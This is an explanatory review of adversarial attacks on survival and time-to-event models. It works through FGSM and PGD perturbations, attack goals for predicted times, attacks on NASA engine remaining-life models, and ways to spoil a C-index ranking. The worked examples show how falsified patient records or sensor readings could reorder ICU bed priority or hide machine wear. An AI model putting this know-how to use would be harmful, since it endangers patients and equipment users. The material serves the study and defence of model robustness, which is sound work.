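# Adversarial Attacks on Survival and Time-to-Event Models

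## Survival data, survival models and adversarial perturbations

A survival model predicts the time until an event, such as a death, a relapse, the breakdown of a pump or a missed loan payment. The name comes from the study of mortality, where the field began. Doctors can use the predictions to decide which patients need attention first, and engineers to decide which machine to service next.

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that moves the prediction where the attacker wants it. Most of the early work dealt with classifiers, where an attack succeeds if the label changes. A survival model instead predicts a time, a curve or a risk ranking, and its training records often stop before the event. Few researchers have attacked or defended survival models directly, and two works matter most. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues,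 December 2024) attacks survival models by editing patients' medical records. *Survival Analysis with Adversarial Regularization* (Potter, Maxenti and Everett, 2023, revised 2025), known by its method's name, SAWAR, trains survival models to withstand changes to their inputs.

### Records that stop early

A survival record has three parts. The covariates x are the model's inputs, such as age, laboratory results or diagnosis codes. The recorded time t is how long observation lasted. The event flag e is 1 if the event happened at t, and 0 if observation stopped at t without the event. *Understanding Predictions in Survival Analysis*, a guide to the Python library scikit-survival, describes five patients in a one-year study of cardiovascular disease. Four of them appear below with two invented covariates, each measured in standard deviations from the average patient.

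| Patient | Age | Kidney function | Recorded time (months) | Event flag | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 0 | lost to follow-up |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 | cardiovascular event |
| C | 0.3 | −0.4 | 3.5 | 0 | withdrew |
| E | −1.0 | 0.6 | 12 | 0 | event-free when the study ended |

Patient B's event was observed. Patients A, C and E are right-censored, so called because the unseen event lies to the right of the recorded time on a timeline.

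A censored time is a lower bound on the event time. We don't know when E's event will occur, for example, but we know it did not occur in the first 12 months. Dropping the censored rows as if they were missing data would leave only B and give a mean event time of 4.5 months, which is impossibly low. Even if A, C and E had all had their events the moment observation stopped, the mean for the four would be (3 + 4.5 + 3.5 + 12) / 4 = 5.75 months. As Chen (2024) points out in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, censored cases may have the characteristics that make the event unlikely, so dropping them discards evidence about who does well. Survival models keep them, usually through a likelihood that increases with the predicted probability of being event-free at the censoring time.

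This works only if, among patients with the same covariates, the time at which observation stops is unrelated to the time of the event. If people leave a study because they are getting worse, the lower bounds on their event times are still correct, but a model trained on them will overestimate survival.

Censored patients are often the majority. Lee, Zame and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHit*, used three medical datasets in which between 51 percent (heart-transplant recipients) and 83 percent of patients were censored.

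### The survival curve, the hazard and the mean time

The survival curve S(t | x) gives, for each time t, the probability that a patient with covariates x has not had the event by t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard h(t | x) is the rate at which the event occurs at time t among those who have not yet had it. Since it is a rate per month (or per day) and not a probability, it can exceed 1. Either function determines the other:

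S(t | x) = exp( − ∫₀ᵗ h(u | x) du )

If a patient's hazard stays at 0.1 per month, the survival curve is exp(−0.1t), and the chance of reaching 12 months without the event is exp(−1.2), or about 30 percent.

To get a single predicted time out of the curve, one can take the area under it:

T̂(x) = ∫ S(t | x) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

The area under the survival curve gives a predicted event time, in which each short interval counts in proportion to the chance that the patient is still event-free during it. With a constant hazard of 0.1 per month, the area is 10 months. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues define the predicted time this way, and their attack tries to change it.

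A model may supply the survival curve only up to some last time, and Chen notes that the mean then needs an assumption about the tail. Cutting off the curve in the example at 12 months gives an area of 7.0 months instead of 10, with no change to the model. Any error that an attacker adds to a mean time also depends on how the tail is handled.

### The Cox model and four neural successors

The Cox proportional hazards model, which dates from 1972, splits the hazard into a part that depends on time and a part that depends on the patient:

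h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(g(x))

Here h₀ is a baseline hazard common to everyone, and g(x) is the patient's risk score. In the original model, the score is a weighted sum of the covariates. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for age and −0.5 for kidney function. B's score is 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, and E's is −1.1. Dividing B's hazard by E's cancels the baseline and leaves exp(1.65), so B's hazard is about 5.2 times E's at every moment. The baseline can change over time, but the ratio between two patients' hazards must stay constant.

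The fitting procedure uses that cancellation. When B had the event at 4.5 months, A and C had already left, so only B and E of these four were still at risk. Given that one of them had the event at that time, the model's probability that it was B is exp(0.55) / (exp(0.55) + exp(−1.1)), or 0.84. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the product of these probabilities over all observed events, which is called the partial likelihood. The baseline does not appear in this product, so a second step estimates it. That step is unnecessary for an order of urgency, because the risk scores already give one.

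*DeepSurv* (Katzman, Shaham and colleagues, 2016) keeps the rest of the Cox model but replaces the weighted sum of covariates with a neural network, trained on the same partial likelihood. On simulated patients whose risk was not a weighted sum of covariates, the linear Cox model ordered pairs of patients with a C-index of 0.507, where 0.5 is chance, and DeepSurv reached 0.649. The gap was smaller on real data from seriously ill hospital patients, where the Cox model scored 0.583 and DeepSurv 0.618.

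CoxCC has the same hazard formula and also uses a network for the score, but its training loss takes less computation. *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression* (Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel, 2019) compares each patient who had the event with a few "controls" drawn at random from those still at risk, instead of with all of them. A single control is often enough. With one control j, the loss for event patient i is log(1 + exp(g(xⱼ) − g(xᵢ))), which shrinks as i's score rises relative to j's.

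Neural multi-task logistic regression (N-MTLR) does not use the Cox formula. Fotso (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Survival Analysis Based on a Multi-Task Framework*, divides time into intervals and uses a neural network to produce scores that together determine the probability of the event in each interval. The scores are linked so that once the event has happened, it counts as having happened in every later interval. The model has no baseline hazard, and the ratio between two patients' hazards can change over time.

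DeepHit also works on a grid of times. Its network ends in a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. There is one probability for each combination of time and kind of event, so DeepHit can handle death from cancer and death from heart disease at once. Lee and colleagues train it with a loss that adds a ranking term to the likelihood. The ranking term penalises the model for putting two comparable patients in the wrong order.

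N-MTLR and DeepHit are closely related. *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks* (2019) proves that N-MTLR's probabilities, like DeepHit's, are a softmax, applied in N-MTLR to running sums of the network's outputs. For an attacker, the difference between these two models and the Cox-type models, DeepSurv and CoxCC, matters more. In the Cox-type models, the covariates act through one number, so a perturbation either raises or lowers the patient's whole survival curve. In N-MTLR and DeepHit, a perturbation can lower the curve at three months and raise it at twelve.

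These four models, which Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked, are no longer new. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) uses DeepSurv and DeepHit as baselines on intensive-care data. Its survival models, built on large language models, reach a C-index of 0.776 to 0.784, compared with 0.766 for DeepSurv, 0.730 for DeepHit and 0.753 for the plain Cox model. DeepSurv's confidence interval overlaps widely with those of the new models, so it is still competitive, but DeepHit's hardly overlaps with them, and it has fallen behind on these data. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) describes a model that keeps the old output method, multi-task logistic regression, but applies it to features from a large network pretrained on tables.

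### Perturbations, budgets and access

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case changes. At prediction time, the attacker replaces the input x with x + δ, where δ is the change, without altering the trained model or the patient's real prognosis.

The perturbation budget limits the size of δ. Without it the problem is trivial, since an attacker could swap in another patient's record. For numerical covariates, the budget is usually a maximum change ε to any single covariate. For the covariates in the table, ε = 0.1 lets age and kidney function each shift by up to a tenth of a standard deviation at the same time. Attacks on diagnosis codes need some other measure of closeness, because no code is a tenth of the way from one disease to another.

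The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the perturbation budget. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute exactly how the output responds to each covariate. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, a capability that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists as "query access" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Some survival models output a full survival curve, while others output only a risk score whose scale means nothing by itself.

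NIST separates all this from data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training records before the model exists. Poisoning a survival model offers more to tamper with, because a training record includes a recorded time and an event flag, and a false flag turns a lower bound into an event. At prediction time the model sees covariates only. (The *SurvAttack* paper does once refer to a manipulated record as "poisoned", but its attack leaves training alone.)

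### FGSM and PGD

A white-box attacker needs a loss L that grows as the prediction gets worse, or as it gets closer to what the attacker wants. The gradient ∇ₓL says how L responds to each covariate. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every covariate by the full budget in whichever direction raises L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Suppose the attacker wants B to look less urgent and sets L = −g(x). With the earlier weights, the gradient is (−0.8, +0.5) and its sign is (−1, +1). At ε = 0.1, B's covariates change from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.6), making B appear slightly younger, with slightly better kidney function. The risk score falls from 0.55 to 0.42. If the baseline hazard is a constant 0.1 per month, B's predicted mean time rises from 5.8 to 6.6 months, while B's event occurred at 4.5 months.

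For a risk score that is a weighted sum, no perturbation within the budget changes the score more than this single step. The change is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so it grows with the number of covariates. With 100 covariates and weights of size 0.1, a budget of 0.1 moves the score by 1.0, which multiplies or divides the hazard by 2.7. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.1, so a model can tolerate random errors and still be easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM raised the error rate of a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

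A neural network's gradient changes as x moves, so one big step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The projection Π moves any covariate that has left the budget back to the budget's edge. Starting from B with α = 0.06, the first step gives (0.94, 0.56). The second would give (0.88, 0.62), which is outside the budget, so Π returns it to (0.9, 0.6). Potter and colleagues print the step without the sign, but they also describe FGSM as PGD with one step, which is true in general only if the step includes the sign.

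Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, and survival losses could behave differently, since some have terms that depend on several patients at once.

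### Who would want to

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in intensive care that causes a critical patient to lose a bed to someone who could have waited. In their example, a patient with a risk score of 0.50 ranks behind patient B before the perturbation and ahead of B after it. They also propose their attack as a test for hospitals to run before deployment. Where survival models schedule maintenance, someone could falsify sensor readings to keep a failing machine in service, and a borrower would benefit from a credit model that predicts a late default. Chen mentions bail decisions based on the predicted time until a person reoffends, which a defendant would want to make longer. Potter and colleagues worry less about attackers than about illegible handwriting and noisy equipment, and they use the worst case within the perturbation budget to prepare for ordinary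 errors.

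## What counts as a successful attack when the output is a number

An attack on a classifier has a boundary to cross. If f(x) is the model's list of class scores, the attack succeeds when the top class changes and the perturbation stays within the budget:

argmax f(x + δ) ≠ argmax f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A regression model outputs a number, such as a house price or a predicted event time, so it has no class boundary for an attack to cross. The most literal adaptation of the classification definition drops the argmax and requires only that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, define adversarial examples for jet-engine data this way, and *Generating imperceptible adversarial examples via low-frequency aware transfer attacks* uses the same condition for models of battery health. By that standard, moving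 a ten-month prediction by one second is a success. The definition does little harm in practice, because both attacks make the error as large as possible, but it gives no way to compare two attacks.

### Four goals for one predicted time

Patient B from the earlier example has a predicted mean time of 5.77 months and had the event at 4.5 months. With a budget of ε = 0.1, an attacker can move B's risk score by at most 0.13 either way, so the predicted time can fall anywhere between 5.07 and 6.57 months. The best value in that range for the attacker depends on the attacker's goal. In the table, y is the true time, θ is a minimum deviation and z is a value the attacker has picked.

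| Goal | What the attacker does | Result for B at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | maximize (f(x + δ) − y)² | 6.57 months; the error rises from 1.27 to 2.07 months |
| Deviation of at least θ | find any δ that moves the output by θ or more | possible for θ = 0.5 months, impossible for θ = 1 |
| Chosen direction | maximize f(x + δ), or minimize it | 6.57 months (later) or 5.07 (earlier) |
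| Chosen value | minimize (f(x + δ) − z)² | z = 6.2 is within reach; z = 9 stays 2.43 months away |

Attacks usually maximize the prediction error. The gradient of the squared error is 2(f(x) − y) · ∇f(x), so its direction depends on whether the prediction is too high or too low. A small step that raises the error therefore pushes the prediction further in the direction it was already wrong. This loss doesn't help an attacker who wants B to look more urgent, because lowering the prediction to 5.07 months would bring it closer to the true value.

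The attacker also needs to know y, and at prediction time nobody knows when B's event will occur. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) uses the model's own clean prediction in place of y. The squared error and its gradient are then both zero at the original input, so FGSM applied there would not change it. A small random first step avoids this problem, but it may also determine whether the attack raises or lowers the prediction. A gradient attack that happens to start downward can end at 5.07 months, a deviation of 0.70, and miss the deviation of 0.80 available by going upward.

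Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, proposed the threshold θ for models that steer cars. They trained a network to add fog to road images and set θ at a steering angle of 0.5 radians, a little under 30 degrees. Their training loss is θ minus the deviation. Since θ is constant, it doesn't affect the gradient, and minimizing the loss as written favors ever larger deviations. So θ is more a minimum for success than a target, and they report an average deviation of about 1 radian.

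Whether a model counts as robust depends on the chosen threshold θ. For B, the model fails at half a month and passes at one. Another approach is to fix θ and search for the smallest perturbation that shifts the prediction by that amount. *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example this way for the predicted life of fuel cells. For B, a one-month deviation takes a budget of 0.123. This budget still depends on θ, but it shows how close the model came to failing. Both papers measure deviation from the clean prediction, not from the true value, so moving B from 5.77 to 5.07 months counts as a success at θ = 0.5 even though the prediction has improved.

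The two remaining goals are closer to what a real attacker would want. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025), which attacks forecasts of financial series, argues that in realistic scenarios the attacker wants to choose the direction of the failure. It builds a target by shifting the price series up or down by a set amount. *INTARG* (2026) lists steering, systematic bias, overestimation and underestimation among the goals that forecasting attacks now include. For B, pushing the prediction earlier cuts the error from 1.27 months to 0.57. This attack would count as a failure if success were measured by error, even though B may now get a bed that someone else needed more.

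For a chosen value, Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, replace the fixed budget with a price. The attacker minimizes the squared distance to the target z plus λ times the squared change in the inputs. For a single linear model with weights w and clean prediction ŷ, their solution reduces to

attacked prediction = ŷ + (z − ŷ) · ‖w‖² / (λ + ‖w‖²)

The prediction always stops short of the target, and a larger penalty λ stops it sooner. For B's risk score, ‖w‖² is 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89, so λ = 0.89 takes the score exactly halfway. With a penalty like that of Tong and colleagues, the attacker changes each covariate in proportion to its weight, so a small change means that the model hardly uses that covariate. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025), which records how far each feature had to move to fool a model of wine quality,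 instead concludes that chlorides might be a particularly vulnerable feature because they hardly moved.

Attacks that push a prediction toward a chosen value can be very effective against simple models. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), a perturbation of 0.2 cut the typical distance between a linear regression's prediction and the attacker's target from 2.27 to 0.36 on California house prices. The target can also be a whole predictive distribution, as in the same paper, or a preset sequence of future values, as in *Fre-CW* (2025).

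### When the right answer moves too

A classifier's output should usually stay the same when its input changes slightly, since a photograph of a handwritten 3 is still a 3 after a tiny shift in its pixels. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, object to applying this standard to regression, where the output has to change when the input does. If risk rises with age, for example, a slightly older patient should get a slightly shorter predicted time. A model that ignored every small change would also ignore large ones, since large changes are made of small ones. It would give every patient the same number, which would make it useless to doctors even though no attack could change its output.

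The objection counts against defences that penalize any response to a small perturbation. If the learned function f is already flatter than the true function f*, such a penalty pushes it further from the truth. Ideally, training would penalize f only where it changes more than f* does. Nobody has f*, so Nguyen and Raff estimate the permissible change from the training data. For each training example i, they find the nearest neighbour j, meaning the example with the most similar inputs, and take the difference between the two true values, |yᵢ − yⱼ|, as the tolerance. Then they draw 100 random perturbations Δ around xᵢ, within a radius proportional to the distance to j, and compute the penalty

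Ω = average over Δ of (f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ + Δ))², counting only changes larger than |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Adversarial Numerical Stability Regularization (ANSR) uses the ordinary squared error plus λΩ as its training loss, where λ now sets the strength of the defence. Suppose one Boston neighbourhood has a median house value of $20,000 and its nearest neighbour in the data has one of $23,000, so the tolerance is 3 (in thousands). A perturbation that moves the output by 2 incurs no penalty. One that moves it by 4 incurs a penalty of 16, the square of the whole change rather than of the excess over the tolerance.

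A tolerance based on the difference between two true values is unreliable, and more so for survival times than for house prices. Two patients with nearly identical covariates may have their events at 2 and 30 months by chance alone, and a tolerance of 28 months would allow almost any change in the prediction. If either patient is censored, the difference cannot be calculated.

Nguyen and Raff tested ANSR on six prediction tasks, using networks with a single small hidden layer and perturbations of up to 0.1 on normalized inputs. On the Boston housing data, the undefended network's mean squared error was 14.7 on clean inputs and 48.9 under PGD. With ANSR, the clean error was almost unchanged at 14.8, and the error under PGD was 25.0. In dollars, the attack raised the root-mean-square error from about $3,800 to $7,000 without ANSR and to $5,000 with it. With a gradient penalty, the kind of defence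 they had criticized, the mean squared error under PGD was 37.3.

The other tasks give a more mixed picture:

- In predicting the number of murders in a community, ANSR cut the error under PGD from 2,010 to 287, a sevenfold gain. But the undefended network's error was already 1,840 without an attack, compared with 252 for ANSR, so most of the gain is simply a better fit.
- In locating CT slices along the body, ANSR cut the error under PGD from 522 to 321 but raised the clean error from 94 to 145.
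- In scoring the risk of malware, the gradient penalty did better than ANSR, with 0.157 under PGD against 0.251.
- In estimating the decay of a ship's gas turbine, PGD multiplied the undefended error by about 95, from 0.00014 to 0.0132. ANSR brought it down only to 0.0127, well within the variation between training runs.

The turbine result is the discouraging one, because predicting wear in a machine is closer to a survival problem than predicting house prices is. ANSR did better on the same ship's compressor, where the error under PGD fell from 0.0173 to 0.0118. Nguyen and Raff also tuned the defences to reduce error under PGD, so the figures don't show how ANSR would fare against an attack designed against it.

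All these errors compare the output at the perturbed input with the true value at the original input. This assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the true answer, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the answer should change. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge in a footnote that the assumption is "not absolutely true" and say they make it for simplicity.

Whether the assumption holds depends on what the attacker changed. Suppose B's model is exactly right, and someone edits B's record to make B look younger and healthier. B's true expected time is still 5.77 months, so the output of 6.57 is wrong by 0.80. If a treatment instead improves B's kidney function from 0.5 to 0.6, the true expected time rises to 6.07 months, and the model's output should rise too. The assumption therefore holds for falsified records, which are the case that matters for most attacks on survival models,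 but not for real changes in the patient. The model receives the same numbers whether a change is real or falsified, so even a perfect model will give a wrong output when the falsified values are plausible.

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, make the same comparison the basis of a theory. Their adversarial risk is the largest gap between the estimate at the perturbed input x′ and the true function at the original x, averaged over inputs:

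R = E [ max over permitted x′ of |f̂(x′) − f(x)|^q ]

Here f(x) is the expected outcome, not one patient's actual outcome, so the measure doesn't count the error that arises because B happened to have the event early, at 4.5 months. Peng and Yang prove that the best achievable risk, in the worst case over smooth true functions, is of the order of a sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary error from learning f with limited data, and the second depends on the size of the perturbation and the smoothness of f. The first term dominates below a critical perturbation size, so attacks smaller than this don't change the order of the risk. Above that size the second term dominates, and a hospital can't reduce it by collecting more data.

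Some perturbations don't change the correct answer. Fog doesn't change where the road goes, so a human driver would turn the wheel by the same amount with or without it. Machiraju and Balasubramanian's criterion is that a person doing the task should give the same answer for both inputs. In such cases the model's output should be stable too, and training on foggy images cut one steering model's average deviation from 1.81 radians to 0.17. Most covariates in a medical record are there because they predict the outcome, so it is rarely this clear that changing one leaves the correct answer the same.

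### Attacks on the remaining life of engines

Engineers attacked predictions of time to failure before anyone attacked a survival model as such. Remaining useful life is the time left before a machine fails or can no longer do its job. Mode and Hoque treat predicting it as plain regression, with sensor readings as input and a single number as output.

Mode and Hoque's data come from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of a large turbofan engine. Ramasso and Saxena (2014), in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, explain that the simulator injects faults of varying severity and adds noise at several stages. Mode and Hoque used the simplest C-MAPSS dataset, which has one kind of fault and one operating condition. The training engines all run until they fail, and NASA supplies the true remaining life of the test engines, so censoring does not arise.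 Ramasso and Saxena note that real-world data, by contrast, rarely follow a fault all the way to failure.

Mode and Hoque used the 37 test engines with at least 150 cycles of data to attack a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, which read the sensor history step by step. They used FGSM with a budget of 0.3 on normalized readings, and the basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) with 100 steps of 0.003. The table gives root mean squared errors. The last column gives the errors when they fed one network the perturbations that the iterative attack had produced for another.

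| Network | Clean error | Rise under FGSM | Rise under the iterative attack | Error under perturbations made for another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.92 | 231% | 394% | 31.13 (from LSTM), 30.45 (from GRU) |
| LSTM | 5.83 | 234% | 451% | 28.45 (from CNN), 19.52 (from GRU) |
| GRU | 5.77 | 194% | 446% | 24.12 (from CNN), 18.65 (from LSTM) |

A 446 percent increase takes the GRU's error from 5.77 to about 31.5. Perturbations made for the CNN, without access to the GRU, raised the GRU's error to 24.12, roughly 70 percent of that increase. All three networks were built for the same dataset, so keeping a model secret is weak protection at least against an attacker who can train a substitute on similar data.

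The attack's stated aim is to trigger early or delayed maintenance, but neither method lets the attacker choose which. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) places Mode and Hoque's work among the early attacks that adapted methods from image recognition by using a squared-error loss. With that loss, the rule from patient B applies. Engines whose life the model overestimates tend to get later predictions, and the rest get earlier ones. An attacker who wants a particular engine to fail in service therefore depends on the model already overestimating its life.

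The most worrying result concerns the shape of the error rather than its size. For one engine, Mode and Hoque tracked the GRU's prediction cycle by cycle. Under attack, it stayed almost constant for 104 cycles with FGSM and 129 with the iterative method before it began to fall, so a maintenance engineer would have seen a healthy machine with no sign of ageing during that time.

It is less clear that anyone could carry out this attack on a live sensor feed. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* criticizes existing attacks for computing a separate perturbation for each input. The GRU takes 80 cycles as input at a time, so a single sensor reading appears in up to 80 successive inputs, and separate perturbations could give it a different false value in each. Someone who tampers with the sensor can record only one value for each reading. This constraint leaves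 the attacker fewer options, so errors from separate perturbations may overstate the danger.

### Late and early predictions

If a model predicts an engine's failure too early, the airline pays for maintenance it didn't need and loses flying time. If the prediction is too late, the engine may fail in the air. Squared error penalizes a 20-cycle error equally in both cases.

Engineers have long scored their models differently. Ramasso and Saxena report that the 2008 challenge on the NASA data used an asymmetric score that accounted for timeliness. For fuel cells, Hu and colleagues give a perfect prediction a score of 1 and halve the score for every 5 percent that a prediction is late or every 20 percent that it is early. If a cell has 100 hours left, a prediction of 90 hours scores 0.71 and a prediction of 110 scores 0.25. The choice of measure can completely change how a model is judged. Without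 any attack, two of the networks that Hu and colleagues compared had root mean squared errors of 0.022 and 0.025 but scores of 0.463 and 0.013.

Yet the attack that Hu and colleagues built still uses a squared error, which counts late and early predictions alike. It maximizes a weighted balance between that error and similarity to the original readings, using a search that keeps a population of candidate perturbations and varies the promising ones. Its real advance is in the constraints. The search clips every altered reading to the physical limits of its sensor, so it can't succeed by inventing an impossible temperature or pressure. (They call the method black-box, but they pick which records to attack partly by the gradient of the model's loss, which someone limited to queries could only estimate.)

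Some newer models are trained with this asymmetry. *A Two-Stage Framework for Small-Sample RUL Prediction on Structurally Complex Time-Series Data*, which took first place in a 2025 engineering challenge, uses a loss that penalizes late predictions. Such a loss tends to make a model err on the early side, so an attack that maximizes squared error would mostly make early predictions earlier. Those errors would waste maintenance, but the test would be falsely reassuring, because an attacker who pushed predictions later could still delay a repair. A test for dangerously late predictions therefore has to fix the direction of the attack in advance.

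### Errors large enough to notice

An attacker may do better with a smaller error, because someone who looks at the output could notice a large one. Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025), in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, attack a linear model that predicts how much a 5G signal weakens between the antenna and the user, using simulated data for central Boston. They push the predictions upward, because users with a high predicted loss could lose access to the base station. They reject the strongest perturbations they tried, reasoning that people would take such a large deviation for an outlier or anomaly.

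The version they chose raised the mean squared error from 38.51 to 51.40 and lowered R², the share of the variation the model explains, from 0.80 to 0.72. They then trained a classifier to recognize tampered records. It was correct about 98 percent of the time, and removing the records it flagged lowered the error to 37.55. But the classifier had been trained on examples of the same attack, which is the easiest case for a detector. The size of the perturbation is also hard to establish, because the paper gives the budget as 1⁻¹⁰, which equals 1 and presumably stands for a much smaller number.

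Mean squared error can also hide how evenly such an attack affects predictions. In a linear model, adding the same perturbation to every record shifts every prediction by the same amount c. If the clean errors average zero, the mean squared error rises by c². A rise of 12.89 would then correspond to an increase of about 3.6 decibels in every user's predicted loss, which is smaller than the model's typical clean error of 6.2. The users' order from strongest signal to weakest would not change.

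## Why spoiling an order differs from flipping labels or enlarging errors

Adding the same amount to every prediction does not change their order. A doctor with two free beds and five patients may look only at the order, so an attack can make every predicted time badly wrong without changing who gets a bed. An attack can also cause the wrong patient to get a bed while hardly changing the average error.

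### The C-index

The usual measure of order is the concordance index, or C-index. When every event time is known, every pair of patients has a true order, and the C-index is the share of pairs that the model puts in that order:

C = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs)

With n patients there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but if some patients are censored, only permissible pairs count, meaning those whose true order is known. The C-index is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a perfectly reversed one, and 0.5 for a model that gives everyone the same prediction, because every pair is a tie. scikit-survival's *Evaluating Survival Models* relates the C-index to Kendall's τ, an older rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, τ = 2C − 1.

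The predictions affect C only through which of the two is larger in each pair. If a function φ is strictly increasing, φ(a) < φ(b) exactly when a < b, so applying φ to every prediction leaves C unchanged. Adding a constant, doubling and taking exponentials are all strictly increasing.

Training losses don't share this invariance. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Value-Monotonicity Matters*, multiplied the risk scores of 800 simulated patients by a wide range of factors. The C-index stayed the same to five decimal places, while the Cox loss (the negative log of the partial likelihood) ranged from about 5.7 to 14.2. An attack could therefore greatly increase the Cox loss without changing the order of any pair of patients.

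### Five patients

Five patients have their events at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months. The model predicts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 months. These predictions are in the right order and have a mean absolute error of 1.4 months. A classifier that labels a patient "event before 5 months" when the predicted time is below 5 gets all five patients right. The table shows what four attacks might do.

| Predictions (months) | C-index | Mean error | Labels flipped |
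|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 (no attack) | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 4, 3, 7, 6, 5 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 0 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 3.1, 3, 7.1, 7, 10 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0 |

Adding 10 months produces by far the largest error but doesn't change the order. The predictions 4, 3, 7, 6, 5 put four of the ten pairs in the wrong order (patients 1 and 2, and all three pairs among patients 3, 4 and 5) without flipping a label. In the last row, the attack spoils the order of two pairs but lowers the average error, so someone who monitored only the error would think the model had improved.

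If every label is still correct, every patient labelled "before 5" still ranks ahead of everyone else. This fixes the order of 2 × 3 = 6 of the ten pairs, so the C-index can't fall below 0.6. The minimum is lower when early events are rare. In a large cohort where a share p of patients have the early event, the share of pairs whose order is fixed is about 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.1 that is 0.18, so an attack could lower the C-index from 1 to 0.18 without flipping any label.

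The C-index doesn't measure harm directly either. Suppose the two beds go to the patients with the earliest predicted events. Under the attack with a C-index of 0.6, patients 1 and 2 still get them. If an attack instead raises only patient 2's prediction, from 4 to 5.1 months, the C-index is 0.9 and the mean error is 1.62, but patient 3 gets patient 2's bed.

### Which pairs a linear model can lose

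For a risk score that is a weighted sum of the covariates, g(x) = w · x, we can work out exactly which pairs are at risk. As with FGSM, a budget of ε per covariate can move the score in either direction by at most

r = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

Raising every patient's score by r keeps the gaps between scores the same, so the order doesn't change. To flip a pair, the attacker lowers the higher score by r and raises the lower one by r, which changes the gap from d to d − 2r. The pair flips if d is less than 2r.

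With w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the absolute weights add up to 1, so r = 0.1 and any gap under 0.2 can flip. Suppose one patient has covariates (1.0, 0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.45, and another has (0.6, 0.4, 0.6) and scores 0.30. Changing the first patient's covariates to (0.9, 0.6, 0.4) lowers the score to 0.35, and changing the second's to (0.7, 0.3, 0.7) raises it to 0.40. The second patient now ranks as more urgent. An attacker who could alter only one record would need a gap under 0.1.

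Dividing the gap by the most that opposed moves can close it, per unit of ε, gives the smallest budget that can flip a pair:

ε* = |w · (xᵢ − xⱼ)| / (2 × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … ))

Any budget above ε* is enough to swap two patients. Patients B and C from the cardiovascular study have risk scores of 0.55 and 0.44 under the weights used earlier (0.8 and −0.5), so a budget of just over 0.04 can swap them. Swapping B with E, who scores −1.1, takes more than 0.63. Multiplying all the weights by ten would increase both the score gaps and r tenfold, so the required budgets would stay the same.

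Vulnerability therefore depends on the gaps between patients' scores, relative to how far the attacker can move a score. The clean C-index doesn't measure these gaps. Two models can both order every pair correctly even if one has wide gaps and the other has gaps so narrow that almost any perturbation closes them.

More covariates generally make the problem worse. If the covariates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a model with a single covariate has about 11 percent of its pairs within reach at ε = 0.1. With 100 covariates of equal weight, about 84 percent are within reach. Like random errors, the natural differences between two patients partly cancel, but the attacker's changes don't. (An attacker can flip any one of these pairs, but not necessarily all of them at once, since a patient can't move up and down at the same time.)

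Real risk scores tend to have many narrow gaps. When most scores crowd around one value and a few lie far out, most pairs of patients have similar scores. Hartman and Richards (2026) argue in *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* that comparisons between patients with very similar risks often dominate the C-index, which then understates how useful a model is for telling apart patients whose risks really differ. The same crowding means that a small perturbation can reverse the order of a large share of pairs.

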